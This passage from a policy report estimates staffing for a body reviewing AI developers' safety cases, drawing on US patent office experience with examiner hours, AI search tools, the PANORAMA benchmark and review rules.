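The body could instead examine fewer cases in depth, since many of the 30 files might be updates to earlier ones. If it gave 10 major cases 2,400 hours each and 20 updates 200 hours each, it would need only about 18 people over the year, even though each major case would get twice as much time as before. It would still need 63 people at the peak if three of six simultaneous cases were major. Someone other than the developer should decide which updates are minor, and the body should give a few randomly chosen updates a full review to see what the short reviews miss.

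The best plan is probably to start early, allow a short extension and use reserves for the remaining work. A body that can't get earlier access should plan for a much larger reserve, or say openly that it can't review every model in full.

### What the patent office learned from AI search

AI tools are another possible reserve, and the patent office has used them since 2021. According to GAO, its main AI tool for examiners was "More Like This", which recommends documents similar to one the examiner has already found. It can extend a good search but may not help an examiner who started by searching in the wrong area. In a fiscal 2024 survey, 46 percent of examiners said they were dissatisfied with their tools for searching prior art. Some complained of crashes, so the figure reflects unreliable software as well as weak AI.

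Examiners complain that the AI tools slow them down, which can happen even when the tools work well. If a tool finds 30 more documents and each takes two minutes to assess, the examiner loses an hour out of about 20. The hour is well spent if one of the documents shows that the invention isn't new, but the office's usage counts don't measure how often that happens.

In July 2025 the office made AI search mandatory for every application, and in February 2026 it added three improved search tools. Squires says the office is also developing tools to help write and review office actions. He says AI has reduced the office's dependence on contractors and strengthened patents by putting foreign prior art on the record more often.

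More foreign prior art could be an improvement, since examiners may have missed documents in languages they don't read. But a longer list of documents doesn't show that examiners made better decisions. Making the search tools mandatory also removed the simplest comparison, between examiners who use them and those who don't. The patent office could still run the tools on patents that the Patent Trial and Appeal Board later cancelled, and count how often they find the document that proved decisive.

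The office also ran a pilot from October 2025 to April 2026 that sent applicants an AI-generated list of possible prior art before an examiner started work. An AI evaluation body could similarly send developers a list of automated objections before they submit a safety case. This would remove obvious faults with little effort. It might also teach developers to write safety cases that pass the automated checks, so reviewers should run other checks that developers haven't seen.

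### Finding evidence and judging it

In *PANORAMA*, Lim, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models handle separate steps of patent examination. They built a dataset from 8,143 US examination records and gave 12 models three tasks. The first was to pick out, from a list of eight documents, those the examiner had used against a claim. The second was to find the relevant paragraph among five. The third was to decide, given the claim and the prior art, whether the examiner had rejected the claim as not new, rejected it as obvious or allowed it.

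| Task | Best score | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the right documents | 77.3 | 5.6 |
| Choose the right paragraph | 63.3 | 27.1 |
| Decide on the claim | 45.4 | 32.3 |

The models were much better at finding evidence than at judging it. They did poorly in the third task even though they were given the relevant documents. GPT-4o mostly rejected claims as obvious when it answered directly, but mostly allowed them when it reasoned first. An office that used it as an examiner could have changed from strict to lenient by rewording the model's instructions.

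These scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026, because the tested models, which also included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far weaker than current ones. Even then, three small models that Lim and colleagues trained on examiners' decisions scored between 48 and 52 on the third task, better than any of the larger models without such training.

The test also measured agreement with the examiner, so a model that correctly spotted a wrongly approved patent would have lost points. Lim and colleagues didn't test human experts on the same tasks, so it is unclear what a good score would be. The good result on the first task doesn't show that a model could do an examiner's search, because choosing from eight documents is much easier than searching millions.

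Safety cases are harder to turn into a test like this because there is no archive of decisions to copy. An evaluation body can instead test an AI reviewer with the same planted flaws it uses to test its staff. It should also vary the wording of the instructions, because a reviewer whose verdict changes with the wording isn't ready to replace a person.

### How much work software could save

The possible savings depend on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose each reviewer spends 240 of their 400 hours running tests, searching records and checking calculations, and the other 160 weighing the argument and discussing it with colleagues. If AI makes the first part five times faster, the total falls to 208 hours, and the body needs 12 people instead of 23. Even if AI reduced the first part to zero hours, the body would still need nine.

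Software could help even more at the peak, because renting more computing power for four weeks is much easier than hiring experts for that time. With the same speed-up, the six cases would need about 30 people instead of 58. The body would have to prepare and test the software beforehand, because it would have little time to fix any failures during a busy month.

AI could also do work that nobody has time for now, such as looking for objections to every sentence of a safety case. If it raised 100 objections to each case and a person needed half an hour to check each objection, the checking would take 50 hours per case, or about one extra reviewer's time over the year. The checking would be worthwhile even if 95 of the 100 objections were wrong, as long as the reviewers would have missed some of the other five.

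Using AI as a second reviewer has some limits. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, and a model shouldn't be the main judge of its own developer's safety case. But sending a confidential safety case to a competitor's servers is hardly acceptable either. The body could run an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model might be somewhat less capable.

Before counting on these savings, a body could randomly assign the software to some sections of each safety case, then compare the hours reviewers spend and the planted flaws they find with and without it. If AI does save time, the body will probably want to use much of that time for deeper reviews, because the models it examines are also becoming more capable.

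### What better working rules would cost

Some of the patent findings concern how reviewers work rather than how many there are, but most of the remedies still take staff time. The amounts of staff time below are for the example with 30 cases and 23 reviewers.

If half of an AI body's reviewers were senior and the body divided their hours by 1.35, as the patent office does at grade 14, it would need about 20 people. Giving everyone the full 400 hours would therefore require about three more. The extra staff are probably worth having, because the senior reviewers would handle the hardest cases.

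A second signature takes less staff time than a second review. If a colleague outside the team spent 80 hours on each case checking the main argument and the weakest evidence, the body would need one or two more people. That colleague should sign only after writing down at least the strongest objection to approval, or the signature could become a formality.

Random assignment costs almost no money, but it requires several qualified reviewers in each subject. A body with 23 reviewers divided among four subjects has about six for each. If two are busy and one used to work for the developer, the body can still choose at random among the other three. A smaller body may have only one suitable reviewer, which makes random assignment impossible.

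Credit for refusals is the hardest of these rules to get right. Examiners told GAO that they receive bonuses for output and timeliness but none for quality. For fiscal 2026, USPTO raised the weights of output and quality in an examiner's rating from 30 to 40 percent each. Output may still matter more in practice because it is much easier to count. A bonus for each refusal would be worse, since it would reward reviewers for rejecting good safety cases. The credit should be extra hours to document and defend an objection. If six cases a year each needed another 200 hours, this would take less than one extra person.

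Protected time for independent tests would require the most additional staff. If reviewers spent a fifth of their hours on tests they designed themselves, in addition to the 400 hours per case, the body would need about six more people. Managers would be tempted to cancel these tests when six cases arrived at once, even though that is when reviewers would otherwise rely most on the developer's evidence. Keeping the tests during those periods would raise peak staffing from 58 people to 73.

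A body that adopted all five rules would need about 31 people in an average year. If it had to choose, it should prioritize independent tests over a second reviewer's signature, because a second reviewer who sees only the developer's evidence can't discover what is missing from it.

| Design choice | Evidence | Strength | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours that don't shrink with seniority | The same examiners granted more patents after promotions cut their hours | Strong on the direction, weaker on the size | About 3 people more than with the patent office's grade 14 factor |
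| A second signature | Grant rates rose most per lost hour when examiners gained signing authority | Moderate, because hours fell at the same time | 1 or 2 people |
| Random assignment among qualified staff | Examiners in the same unit differ widely; pollution audits in Gujarat became more honest under a package that included random assignment | Strong on the differences, moderate on the remedy | Little money, but reviewers know each developer less well |
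| Credit for refusals | A refusal takes an examiner more work than a grant | Good on the problem, weak on the remedy, which none of these studies tested | Less than 1 person |
| Protected time for independent tests | Patent examiners relied almost entirely on documents they had found themselves | Moderate, because the evidence is indirect | About 6 people, and more at the peak |
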